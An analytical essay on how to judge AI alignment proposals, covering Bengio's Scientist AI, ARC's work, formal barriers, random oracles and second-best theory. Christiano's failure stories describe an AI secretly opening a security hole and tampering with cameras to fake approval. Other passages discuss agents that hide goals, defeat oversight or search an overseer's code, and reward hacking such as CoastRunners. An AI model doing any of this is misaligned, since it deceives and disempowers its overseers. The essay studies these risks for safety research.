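The conditional benefit therefore depends heavily on who would adopt the approach. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of the AI race, and they hope countries will agree more easily if they can get the benefits of AI safely. They also concede that people might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a rogue one. In that case, a predictor that never acts would not be enough on its own.

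Critics add that a system that can't act would lose to one that can. The 2026 paper responds by proposing that separate, auditable code search and use tools, while the predictor only predicts. Bengio went further in the interview with Wiblin, saying he believed the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The theorem does not cover such agents, and the paper warns that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure it was designed to avoid.

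### Too easy or too hard

The size of the benefit also depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which expands on an idea of Chris Olah's, ranks levels of difficulty by what it would take to align an AI powerful enough to transform society. The right-hand column applies the scale to a Scientist AI used as a check on agents.

| Level | What would be enough | What the check might add |
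|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without reckless goals | Little against misalignment, perhaps more against misuse |
| 2 | Careful use of human feedback | As above |
| 3 | Human feedback plus feedback from AI | As above |
| 4 | Oversight that works on tasks people can't judge unaided | Possibly a lot, as a form of such oversight |
| 5 | Such oversight, improved with research by AI | Possibly a lot, also as a research tool |
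| 6 | Oversight with tools that inspect a model's inner workings | Some, if it catches deception that behaviour doesn't reveal |
| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous systems | Doubtful, since agents at this level routinely defeat oversight |
| 8 | A theory worked out before the systems exist | Very doubtful, though predictions might help with the theory |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | Little, since the predictor is itself a neural network |
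| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible | No safe agents, but perhaps evidence against building them |

If alignment is easy, the check is largely redundant because the agents would have been safe without it. If alignment is very hard, the check may not hold. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to know whether it would work against a powerful agent that hides its goals. The check makes the most difference if alignment is moderately hard. Suppose an evaluator assigns a probability of 40% to difficulty levels 1 to 3, 40% to levels 4 to 6, and 20% to levels 7 to 10. Suppose also that existing methods are enough at levels 1 to 3, and that the check would work at levels 4 to 6 but not above. Agents would then be safe in 80% of cases, though the check would change the outcome in only 40%.

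The levels are only ranked, so the step from 7 to 8 may be much larger than the step from 2 to 3. An evaluator can assign a probability to each level, but an average difficulty of 4.6 would be meaningless. An approach that makes no difference at most levels may still be worth pursuing if it covers a level that no other approach does. According to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Olah thought researchers should look for work of this kind, just beyond what existing methods can handle.

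### What would remain after full success

Full success for a Scientist AI means that its probabilities match the best estimate anyone could make from its data. This is a high standard, but it still leaves several risks:

- *Missing data.* If the data contain no trace of a new hazard, the system may honestly report a low risk and let a harmful action through. The theorem measures danger by the same best estimate, so it would not count this as a failure.
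- *Misuse.* People could use honest predictions to plan an attack. Bengio and colleagues leave this outside their argument.
- *Silence.* The safety check works by withholding answers, which assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. In a hospital, failing to warn about a patient could be the harmful event.
- *Accumulation.* Many small risks can each pass the check and still add up to a large one.

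To illustrate the last of these, suppose the check blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of disaster (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.1 or more. The system could then give 100 answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.05, and all of them would pass. If the increases add up, the total is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises a risk of one in 10,000 to about 1.5%. The 2026 paper notes this gap and says that anyone who deploys the system must show how the limit on single answers keeps the total within bounds.

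### Side effects

A predictor this good would also give someone most of what they need to build a dangerous agent. They could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues describe this route and want safety checks, security measures and laws to block it. If the model leaked, the safety checks and security measures would probably not go with it, leaving only the laws.

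Faster science is also a mixed benefit. Hubinger's worry about STEM AI applies here, although less strongly because a Scientist AI could also work on alignment. An evaluator should count only the acceleration beyond what would have happened anyway. If other companies would have had equally powerful models within a month, the proposal brings the danger forward by a month at most.

A less obvious drawback is false reassurance. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out that a technique too weak for the true difficulty of alignment can still make a system look aligned. It may also make the system more useful, so companies deploy it more widely while its faults stay hidden. A check that catches every clumsy agent but misses the clever ones could have this effect. More ordinary drawbacks include the computing power needed to review each action and the harmless actions that a cautious limit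 would block.

### The work at LawZero

Bengio now develops the idea at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025, which had about 30 employees by February 2026. Its main result so far is the safety argument of July 2026. LawZero's announcement of the result, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), claimed that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The paper itself is more careful, giving accuracy and safety separate arguments with separate assumptions, some of which it supports only informally.

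Much of the method is also unsettled. The system depends on a program that sorts raw text into statements of the form "someone wrote that X" and direct observations. The paper lists what this program must do but gives no algorithm for it. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions and is working on versions of the system that can act.

Critics cited by Wiblin doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice. They also fear that it will come too late, because the leading models improve so fast and cost so much to match. The objection about timing mainly concerns feasibility, but delay would also reduce the conditional benefit, since a check that arrives after companies depend on unchecked agents will prevent less harm. The 2025 plan allowed for short timelines by starting with a simpler check, which developers would make by adapting an existing language model. That version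 could be ready much sooner, but the existing model would have learned by imitating people, which is one of the sources of hidden goals that the full design is meant to remove.

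## What can be tested on paper before a method exists?

LawZero has not published an algorithm for its text-sorting program, and the program doesn't exist, so nobody can run experiments on it. An evaluator can still ask whether anyone could write the program given unlimited computing power, whether there is a plausible scenario in which it fails, and whether it is mathematically impossible.

### A program for an impossibly large computer

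In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first paper on computer chess. It described how to play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. The search is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no physical computer could complete it. Shannon also described weaker programs that would look only a limited number of moves ahead and judge positions by counting pieces. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 47 years later. That required new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

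*Unbounded analysis* means checking whether anyone could write a program that solves a problem if the computer could be as large as they liked. If nobody could, faster hardware would not remove the obstacle. Edgar Allan Poe ran into this kind of obstacle in 1836, when he wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued, correctly, that it concealed a human operator, but also that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no single move follows necessarily from a chess position. He had noticed the real difficulty, the number of possible moves, but did not have the idea of searching through them, so a faster machine would not have helped him.

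AI alignment as a whole does not yet pass this test, because nobody can write a program that would be a reliably good AI even on an unlimited computer. Researchers therefore look for unbounded solutions to parts of the problem. An early result was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's complete specification of an agent that maximises a reward signal from its sensors. It assumes unlimited computing power and an impermeable barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. AIXI isn't aligned with anyone, but because the specification was complete, critics could identify exactly where it was misaligned.

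Nobody can run a program that needs unlimited computing power, so mistakes that running it would expose can survive on paper. One such mistake is to assume away the hard part of the problem. For example, researchers want to know how an AI could build a successor and have good reason to expect it to keep the same goals. The hard part is trusting a successor whose actions the AI cannot predict one by one. Assuming that the AI can simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do removes that difficulty. It also limits the AI to building successors weaker than itself, because a machine has to be larger than any machine it simulates exactly. The remedy is to add a requirement that restores whatever was assumed away. Here, the AI would have to approve its successor on the basis of general facts about the design. Researchers found that even when they assumed an unlimited search for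 logical proofs, they still did not know how to build such an agent, which suggests that the new version kept at least some of the difficulty.

The other characteristic mistake is to hide the hard part in an undefined term. AIXI's barrier between agent and environment is unrealistic because a real agent can damage its own hardware, for instance by dropping an anvil on its head. A theorist might remove the barrier and have the agent add up the expected effects of an action on its reward, "plus the value of all effects on the agent itself". Nobody could program this formula without knowing how to calculate the last term, even though it looks complete. A chess program that picks "the move with the most goodness" has the same fault.

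A paper is suspiciously easy to write if it treats an unsolved requirement as already met. LawZero at least avoids this mistake, because it lists the text-sorting program as an open requirement. It isn't obvious that more computing power would help build that program, though, since what's missing seems to be a rule for what counts as a direct observation.

### Algorithms and failure stories

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a different test for methods that would have to work with real machine learning. *My research methodology* (2021) calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. Christiano looks for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in an egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive AI. He sketches an algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story of how it fails. If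 he finds even one, he goes back and revises the algorithm. He finds this quicker than working out how a method would behave in practice. A method that passed this test would also not depend on guesses about what future AI will be like.

Christiano begins with human feedback. A model learns to predict what an AI's cameras would show after each possible action, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans that would get high ratings. In the failure story, the model understands the world better than the people do. Under some plans, the AI gains influence in ways that people cannot see, perhaps by changing a settings file to open a security hole, and then uses that influence to tamper with the cameras. The faked video can look better than any real future, so the search selects a plan that produces it. This story is a counterexample to the claim that high ratings for predicted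 outcomes are enough in every plausible case. It doesn't show that the failure will happen, and Christiano considered it likely eventually but far from certain.

*Iterated amplification* gives the people AI assistants that can point out consequences they have missed. In the next failure story, the AI found its model of physics through an enormous search. The search was far more complex than anything the AI does when answering a question, so nobody can divide it into pieces for assistants to check. The model can predict events off camera, such as which program a computer is running, but people cannot access these predictions. People who use the model can still be misled by what the cameras show, while those who refuse to use it fall behind competitors who do. Christiano applies this story to a family of methods in which AI helps human judges, including debate.

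*Imitative generalization* changes the search so that developers look only for models that people can understand, perhaps with help, and use to predict the same data. People could then work out for themselves whether someone had tampered with a camera. In Christiano's story of how this could fail, the AI's model describes the world atom by atom, and the AI reads the camera data directly off the simulated atoms. A version that people could understand would need the same facts about atoms, plus facts linking those atoms to things like cameras and burglars. These links make the model longer without improving its predictions, so a search that favours short models, as the Scientist AI's does, would leave them out.

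Christiano then noticed that this story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He could repair it by supposing that the AI uses concepts that are simpler than atoms but still alien to people, and he thinks this version could happen. The repaired story refutes the most obvious forms of imitative generalization but not necessarily every refinement, since the proposal is still a loosely defined family of algorithms.

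In each of these stories, the AI's model contains information that people need but cannot get. Bengio also had to address this problem, which is called eliciting latent knowledge. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, illustrates it with a model that predicts a bank's security footage. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict a peaceful scene even though it contains, in some sense, the information that a burglary took place. The visitor found the idea philosophically sensible but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

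### What surviving the stories would show

In 2021, Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He hoped a failed search would at least identify simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable, or explain why alignment is impossible in the worst case.

A strategy that survived every story about how it could fail would still need experiments. The argument for it might show that safe training takes only a limited amount more resources than ordinary training, but it matters a great deal whether the factor is 1.01 or 101. Experiments might also reveal failures that nobody had imagined. Christiano expected the practical work to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude. He wanted both to proceed at the same time, partly because he saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming.

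One objection is that nobody has defined "plausible". A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that the method becomes a general paranoia if the word covers anything logically and physically possible, and no longer deals with the worst case if it covers only likely failures. Christiano replied that no firm line is needed, because researchers can keep going until even the most plausible remaining failure is obviously implausible. He treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He also compares the method to early cryptography, where researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since nobody can describe a whole world as exactly as a graph.

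This reply is good enough for someone choosing what to research, because a false alarm only leads to some extra thought. It is less satisfactory for someone deciding what to fund, because the bar for rejection is so low that the method will rule out some proposals that would have worked. An evaluator should therefore treat a failure story as refuting the claim that a proposal works whatever AI turns out to be like. The evaluator also needs some idea of how likely the story is to lower the estimate of feasibility by a particular amount.

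### ARC's programme in 2026

ARC now has a more specific plan, which Christiano, who has returned as its executive director, describes in *Returning to ARC*. Researchers would explain a network's behaviour in training from its internal workings, use the explanation to predict how the network will behave elsewhere, and train it against those predictions. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and sees this plan as a backup in case they do.

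Much of the current work concerns the *matching sampling principle*, which the talk *Low probability estimation* presents as a conjecture. It holds that whatever researchers can estimate by running a system on random samples, they can estimate at least as well by analysing its structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the roughly one billion numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors, and 520 of the 1,000 they check at random do. Sampling would give an estimate of 52%. A structural estimate might assume that even and odd are equally common and that one number's result gives no information about another's. It would then correct only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which leaves it almost exactly at 50%.

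The structural estimate could be badly wrong if its assumptions are false, but it does not depend on unseen cases resembling the seen ones. This matters for safety because a model may behave well in every test and still do something catastrophic on a rare input.

So far, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on average for simple networks with random weights, and has launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on it. Trained networks are much harder because training adds structure. According to the same researcher, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate. It has also spent little time on real-world data or on what behaviour the finished tools should be used to reward.

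Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless. To plan for this worst case, ARC intends to watch training and record structure as it appears.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks failure might become clear within 6 to 12 months. His earlier estimate of 25–50% concerned a strategy that only had to look right on paper, so the 10% doesn't revise it. He now thinks his 2016 essay put too much weight on developing new methods, and that scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment research.

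### What a proof of difficulty covers

A failure story is about one algorithm or one family of algorithms, but a mathematical proof can sometimes cover every possible method. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how long people and capable AI agents would take to coordinate. The final version is *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

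Nayebi models alignment as agreement among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives, such as helpfulness and privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of a task. The agents begin with different beliefs and update them as they exchange messages. They agree once every pair's expected scores on every objective differ by at most a tolerance ε, with a probability above 1 − δ. If ε is 0.1, for example, a doctor who expects a treatment plan to score 0.80 for safety agrees with an AI that expects 0.72.

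The main results assume perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. They also assume that messages arrive intact, nobody misreports, and everyone knows which states the others can tell apart. The agents can start with different beliefs, and ν measures how far apart those beliefs are. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Setting | What Nayebi proves |
|---|---|
| Any way of exchanging messages | Some cases need at least M × N² × log(1/ε) bits |
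| Agents first establish shared beliefs, and each bit shifts the evidence only so far | Some cases need at least M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Nayebi's own procedure, unlimited computing power | M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²) messages are always enough |
| A sampling procedure, limited computing power | Agents eventually agree, but the guaranteed time grows exponentially with D |

The top row implies that doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum communication needed, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. With 5 objectives and 2 agents, M × N² is 20. With 50 objectives and 20 agents, it is 20,000. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but this follows only if the number of values is enormous. With a thousand values, the minimum would be a thousand times that for one value, which might be feasible.

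These lower bounds also apply to "some cases", in which Nayebi chose the objectives and starting beliefs to make agreement hard. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for ideal agents, it can only be harder for real ones. That is right for the same tasks, but real tasks may have structure that makes them easier, and Nayebi recommends looking for procedures that exploit it.

The results for limited agents need similar care. In one example, two agents with shared starting beliefs and very loose tolerances discuss a single objective. The formula gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the universe has about 80. This is how long one procedure might take, not proof that every procedure must be so slow. However, Nayebi proves that any procedure of the same sampling type can need exponentially many samples when the agents' beliefs differ only about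 something very rare. The basic difficulty is that a hazard that occurs in one case in a million takes about a million random samples to turn up.

Nayebi concludes from results like these that "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. That seems too strong, because the proofs cover particular families of procedures and specially constructed cases. Nayebi more convincingly advises overseers to concentrate their checks on the situations where failure would be worst instead of spreading them evenly.

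Not every proposal requires agreement about everything. Nayebi says that a follow-up paper found a small set of values that is enough for corrigibility as Soares and colleagues defined it. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* presents this result alongside the lower bounds, as a safer option within a difficult problem. The bounds therefore give evaluators a reason to prefer narrow targets to a complete account of human values.

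### Limits on all programs and on one program

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues make the more sweeping argument that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever do harm. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes, for every possible P. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

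*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021) accepts the theorem but not the conclusion. The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but developers want to check a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have formally proved that an operating system works as specified, and they can write other programs in a way that makes such proofs easier.

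Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its own work, which would bring the problem back. CSER answers that developers could design the AI not to do so, since useful tasks don't require arbitrary programs. CSER does not claim that the consequences of running a complex AI would be easy to predict in practice.

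This reply works well for programs that engineers write by hand. It is weaker for neural networks, because training produces them and nobody designs their inner workings to be easy to check. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal that deciding whether a network has a given alignment property over all its inputs is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of tests can't generally certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited. Großmann acknowledges that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. They count heavily against a proposal for one test that works on all AI systems, but much less against a proposal to prove a property of a system built to be verified.

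### How much does failure in the ideal case count?

Unbounded analysis and Nayebi's bounds both suggest that failure under ideal conditions counts heavily against a proposal, while success under those conditions shows little about how it would perform in practice.

johnswentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, compares research to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. Petrol stations are everywhere, so the driver can ignore them until the harder parts of the plan are settled, but someone with an electric car has to plan around charging points. In AI, data and computing power are like the petrol stations because they are becoming cheap, so the hard problems are those that would remain if both were unlimited. Removing a limit can't make a problem harder, because any solution that works within the limit also works without it.

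Suppose 20 out of 100 proposals would work in practice. All 20 would also work with unlimited computing power. If half of the other 80 would too, 60 proposals would pass the ideal test, and 20 of those would work in practice. Passing would therefore raise a proposal's chance of working from 20% to about 33%, while failing would reduce it to zero.

In practice, the test can wrongly reject good proposals. If it rejected 5 of the 20 good ones, a proposal that failed would still have a 5 in 45 chance of working, or about 11%. Such mistakes happen partly because critics have usually just failed to find an ideal solution, as Poe did with chess, and haven't proved that none exists.

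A failure found on paper can also come from the idealisation itself. A reader of johnswentworth's post raised the "malign universal prior", a theoretical worry about Solomonoff induction, which is an ideal form of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data. Some of those programs might contain agents that manipulate whoever relies on the predictions. Existing algorithms don't show this problem, and it may be peculiar to one ideal method. johnswentworth replied that unlimited computing power allows designers to use Solomonoff induction but doesn't require it, so if they can avoid the problem by using another method, it isn't a hard problem.

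That reply works when the idealisation gives designers more options, but not when it makes the AI more capable or more consistent than a real one would be. Suppose perfect play in chess leads to a draw, which nobody has proved. No program could then force a win against a perfect opponent, but plenty could still beat people. Similarly, a safety measure might fail against an AI that finds every loophole but work against the AI developers actually have. In a related case, Cullen and colleagues tried to avoid the shutdown theorems by training a less consistent kind of agent. Before counting a failure in the idealised case against a proposal, an evaluator should therefore check whether it would still occur without the idealisation.

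Christiano faces a version of this problem because the models in his stories simulate atoms or follow simple rules of logic, and real networks don't do either so neatly. He replies that a technique that fails for simple thinking is unlikely to work for complex thinking. A larger, messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but they are less likely to understand every part. His presumption is sensible, though his main support for it is that he has seen no alignment method that gets its safety from complexity.

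The second half of the asymmetry, that success in an ideal setting doesn't guarantee success in practice, holds up better. The number of messages Nayebi's ideal agents need to reach agreement grows fairly modestly with the size of the problem, but the guarantee for agents with limited computing power is useless even in a tiny example. An ideal success shows that the target is coherent and that its designers are not in Poe's position. How much more it shows depends on whether anyone can bound the loss in moving from the ideal system to a real one. Cryptographers have theorems that do this for some schemes, and the complexity results for debate are an attempt to bring an ideal argument closer to what real judges and models can compute.

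## When do the benefits depend on the method?

The benefit of reaching a target is often *method-dependent*, meaning that its size or sign changes with the implementation path. Evaluators who judge the target separately from its method assume that the benefit is the same on every path, and they can badly misjudge a proposal when it isn't.

Suppose a Scientist AI might come into use as a check on agents in three ways. Developers might build the full design, adapt an existing language model to save time, or train the predictor on the results of its own answers, which Bengio and colleagues warn against. The figures are invented, and the benefits are relative to the default outcome.

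| Path | Chance that developers take it (p) | Benefit if they do (b) | p × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Adapted language model | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Predictor trained on its own results | 0.1 | −15 | −1.5 |

In the remaining 40% of cases nobody builds anything, so the benefit is zero. The expected value of the proposal is the sum of the last column:

*V = Σ pᵢbᵢ = 2.0 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1*

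Here pᵢ is the chance that developers take path i, and bᵢ is the benefit if they do. An evaluator who assessed only the ideal version would put the benefit at 10 and the total feasibility at 0.6, and would multiply them to get 6, which is more than five times too high.

Multiplying gives the right answer only if the benefit is an average over the paths, weighted by their probabilities. Here that average is 1.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.83. A simple average of the three benefits treats the worst path as being as likely as the others and gives −1, which would make the proposal look harmful. But calculating the weighted average requires a p and a b for every path, which means assessing the benefits and the methods together. This is a serious argument against separating the two assessments.

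The problem is more serious because developers can often save time by leaving out safeguards, so the easiest path may be the least beneficial. If the adapted model and the predictor trained on its own results swapped probabilities, V would be −2.3, even though total feasibility would stay at 0.6 and the ideal benefit at 10. Technical progress can also make a proposal worse. If a discovery raised the chance of the harmful path from 0.1 to 0.2 and changed nothing else, feasibility would rise to 0.7 but V would fall to −0.4.

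### A proof that no real system inherits

Sometimes no implementation path delivers the benefit of the ideal system. Cryptographers have proved that this can happen with their own methods. Many cryptographic schemes use a *hash function*, which turns a message of any length into a short string that looks random. Proving these schemes secure is difficult, so cryptographers often analyse an ideal version in which a *random oracle* replaces the hash function. The oracle gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer if anyone repeats the question. Everyone can consult it, including attackers. Once the designers have proved the ideal scheme secure, they replace the oracle with a real hash function and hope that the scheme stays secure.

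In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real function in its place. Choosing a better hash function would not make these schemes secure.

The proof uses the fact that a real hash function is a program with a short description that everyone can read, so an attacker can send that description as a message. It starts with a secure signature scheme, in which a signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and adds a deliberately unsafe rule. Before signing, the signer treats the message as the description of a hash function, runs that function on the message, and compares the result with the oracle's answer to the same message. If they match, the signer reveals the secret key. Otherwise, it signs as usual.

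With a random oracle, this rule is almost harmless. The oracle's answer is unrelated to any function described in the message, so if answers are 256 bits long, each message has at most a one in 2^256 chance of producing a match. With a real hash function, the attacker sends the signer a description of that function. The signer runs the function on that description and compares the result with the "oracle's" answer. Both now come from the same function, so they are certain to match and the attacker gets the key.

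This version defeats one chosen family of hash functions. To defeat every family with a single scheme, Canetti and colleagues let the message also specify the function's family. The signer might then have to run very slow programs, so in the final version the attacker does that work and supplies a short proof of the match, which the signer can check quickly.

Someone who read only the security proof might rate this scheme's benefit at 10, but no implementation path would achieve that. An AI proposal could have a similar weakness if its safety argument assumes that an agent can interact with its overseer only by asking it questions, because a real agent might obtain the overseer's code and search it for an input that wins approval.

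One defence of ideal models is that nobody would use a signature scheme with such a rule except to prove a point, and Canetti and colleagues call their own examples "unnatural". They disagreed so much about the implications that they published three separate conclusions. Canetti called the random oracle a bad abstraction, because almost any scheme can be altered slightly so that it stays secure in the ideal model but has no secure implementation. But he accepted another common idealisation, which treats networked computers as simple machines that each run one algorithm, because he believed that a protocol that is secure in that model does have secure implementations.

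Goldreich thought the random oracle might serve as a sanity check. Designers should drop a scheme that fails, but if it passes, they can't conclude anything about its real security. (Unbounded analysis has much the same asymmetry.) Halevi was more favourable, and much preferred standards built around schemes with random-oracle proofs, because such a proof rules out a broad class of attacks, often the ones that are easiest to find.

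Later experience mostly supports Halevi. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *The Random Oracle Model*, argue that there is no evidence that a proof's need for a random oracle indicates a real weakness in the protocol. They also give several examples of protocols that avoided random oracles and ended up with weaknesses that the originals lacked. The theoretical attacks have become somewhat less artificial. A recent one concerns the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a common technique in which a hash function replaces the random challenges that one party would otherwise send to another. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, writes that this attack makes general proofs of security for the technique impossible. However, he considers the situations it covers still highly contrived and does not expect it to lead to practical attacks.

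An ideal model can be a useful guide even when no theorem connects it to real systems. Cryptographers can support their trust in such a model with years of failed attacks on real schemes, but a new AI proposal has no such record. A cryptographer can also leave a foolish rule out of a scheme, while AI developers can't exclude strange designs as easily because they don't write a trained network's inner workings by hand.

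It helps to identify which features of the ideal system the safety argument uses. No real family of functions avoids every pattern that would be rare with a random oracle, an idealised function with random outputs. But for any single such pattern that is easy to recognise, Canetti and colleagues prove that there is a family in which attackers cannot find it, provided that the inputs are short compared with the function's description. A safety argument that needs the system to avoid only one such pattern may therefore carry over to a real system, but one that needs it to avoid all of them cannot.

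### When part of a good thing is worse than none

People may also reach only part of a target. A system with four of five desired properties may be much worse than one with all five. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956. Their *theory of the second best* says that if people cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the others may no longer be an improvement.

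Suppose a factory's product is worth €12 more to the keenest buyer than it costs to make, and this surplus falls steadily to zero by the twelfth unit. Each unit also causes €4 of damage to the neighbours. An ideal economy would have competing producers and a pollution tax equal to the damage. The table shows the net benefit to everyone, including the neighbours.

| | No pollution tax | Tax of €4 a unit |
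|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 6 units, €30 | 4 units, €24 |
| Competition | 12 units, €24 | 8 units, €32 |

A monopolist restricts sales to keep the price high, which also limits pollution. Introducing competition without a pollution tax would double output and reduce the net benefit from €30 to €24. Introducing the tax without competition would also reduce it to €24, because the monopolist would cut an output that was already too low. Doing both would raise the net benefit to €32.

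In *Economic Policy with and without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey (2017) writes that he and Lancaster had intended the result only as a warning to policymakers not to apply the rules for an ideal economy one at a time and assume that each will help. He rejects the idea that policymakers should therefore do nothing until they have worked out the best attainable state of the whole economy, since nobody could work that out.

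In AI, a *near miss* is a system that comes close to the target but does more harm than one that misses by a wide margin. Developers can rarely write down everything people care about, so an AI will probably pursue a stand-in for the real objective. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns that even if the stand-in is "almost" right, the outcome that scores best on it could be disastrous. In a harmless example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

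The stakes would be higher in a hospital. Suppose doctors want an AI to choose the treatment that gives a patient the most good months, but developers train it only to extend life:

- Treatment A gives 4 months with mild pain, which the patient values as 3 good months.
- Treatment B gives 6 months with moderate pain, which the patient values as 4.
- Treatment C gives 9 months of agony, which the patient considers worse than dying now and values at −3.

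An AI that knows only about options A and B will correctly recommend B. A more capable one will discover C and recommend that instead. An AI with a completely mistaken objective would probably have failed its first test and never reached a patient. One with a nearly correct objective is more dangerous here because it works well enough for the hospital to trust it.

The harm also depends on how hard the system optimises, which is part of the method. Gabriel mentions *quantilizers*, a proposed kind of agent that is indifferent between the options in a top tier instead of always choosing the best one. If the top tier here were B and C, and the agent picked each half the time, the average value to the patient would be 0.5 instead of −3, even with the same flawed objective.

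Not every shortfall does harm, though. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Wolfgang Schwarz explains that the theorem concerns quantities that trade off against each other, so that the value of one depends on the amount of the others. If each good contributes separately to the total, and more of it is always better, getting as close as possible to the ideal seems right. When more isn't always better, the closest option may not be the best. In Schwarz's example, the ideal amount of something is 7 but only amounts below 6 are possible, and 2 might be the best choice. Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, extends the theorem well beyond economics, but he also argues that its implications are more specific than people usually think.

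Partial adoption of the Scientist AI's check on agents seems to be better than none. In the earlier example, it cut the total risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and the risk would fall further with each additional developer who installed the check. But if the check gave companies false reassurance and they deployed twice as many agents, the risk could rise to about 16%. An evaluator should therefore ask whether failing to achieve part of a target affects the value of the rest.

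Sometimes nobody can tell whether the benefits depend on the method. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who know nothing about how a market's distortions interact should follow the rules for an ideal economy. Lipsey replies that Ng's argument works only if the economy starts from the ideal state. From any other starting point, the same reasoning favours leaving things as they are. Suppose welfare is 100 − x², where x is the distance from the best attainable point, and society is at x = 3. One step towards that point would raise welfare by 5, and one step away would lower it by 7. If both directions are equally likely, the expected change is −1.

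This is good advice for a policymaker who can leave things as they are. It applies less well to AI, because other developers keep building while the evaluator waits. Evaluators also usually know something about whether a partial version would help or harm, and even weak evidence could outweigh a small expected loss like this one.

### When building changes the goal

A target that is clear at the start can still change as people try to build it. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) argues against the view that programmers should finish specifying what a program must do before they start to implement it.

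One of their reasons is that the available technology may force a change to the specification. For example, a stack is a list of data from which a program always takes the newest item. A programmer who stores it in an array, a fixed-size block of memory, may limit how many items it can hold, even if the specification set no limit. Their other reason is that a method may suggest improvements. Someone writing a text editor's search command might reuse an existing routine that recognises wild cards, symbols that stand for any text, and then decide to add wild cards to the specification.

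In AI safety, Cullen and colleagues similarly changed the specification to suit a method by measuring usefulness narrowly. Olah's case is closer to the wild cards, because the tools that might make a microscope AI possible also led to another goal, checking ordinary models for faults before release.

Gabriel argues that the choice of method may affect which moral values an AI can have. He questions what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values people choose later. His main example is reinforcement learning, which aims to maximise total reward over time. This aim fits well with act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that creates the most happiness.

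Rights are harder to express as a score to maximize, because a right rules out certain acts even when they would increase the total. Suppose developers encode a patient's right to refuse treatment as a penalty of 50 points. The agent will respect the refusal if overriding it would gain 40 points, but not if overriding it would gain 60. Developers can impose fixed constraints instead, but Gabriel notes that they would have to specify these completely in advance, and that the resulting agents tend to follow them only approximately.

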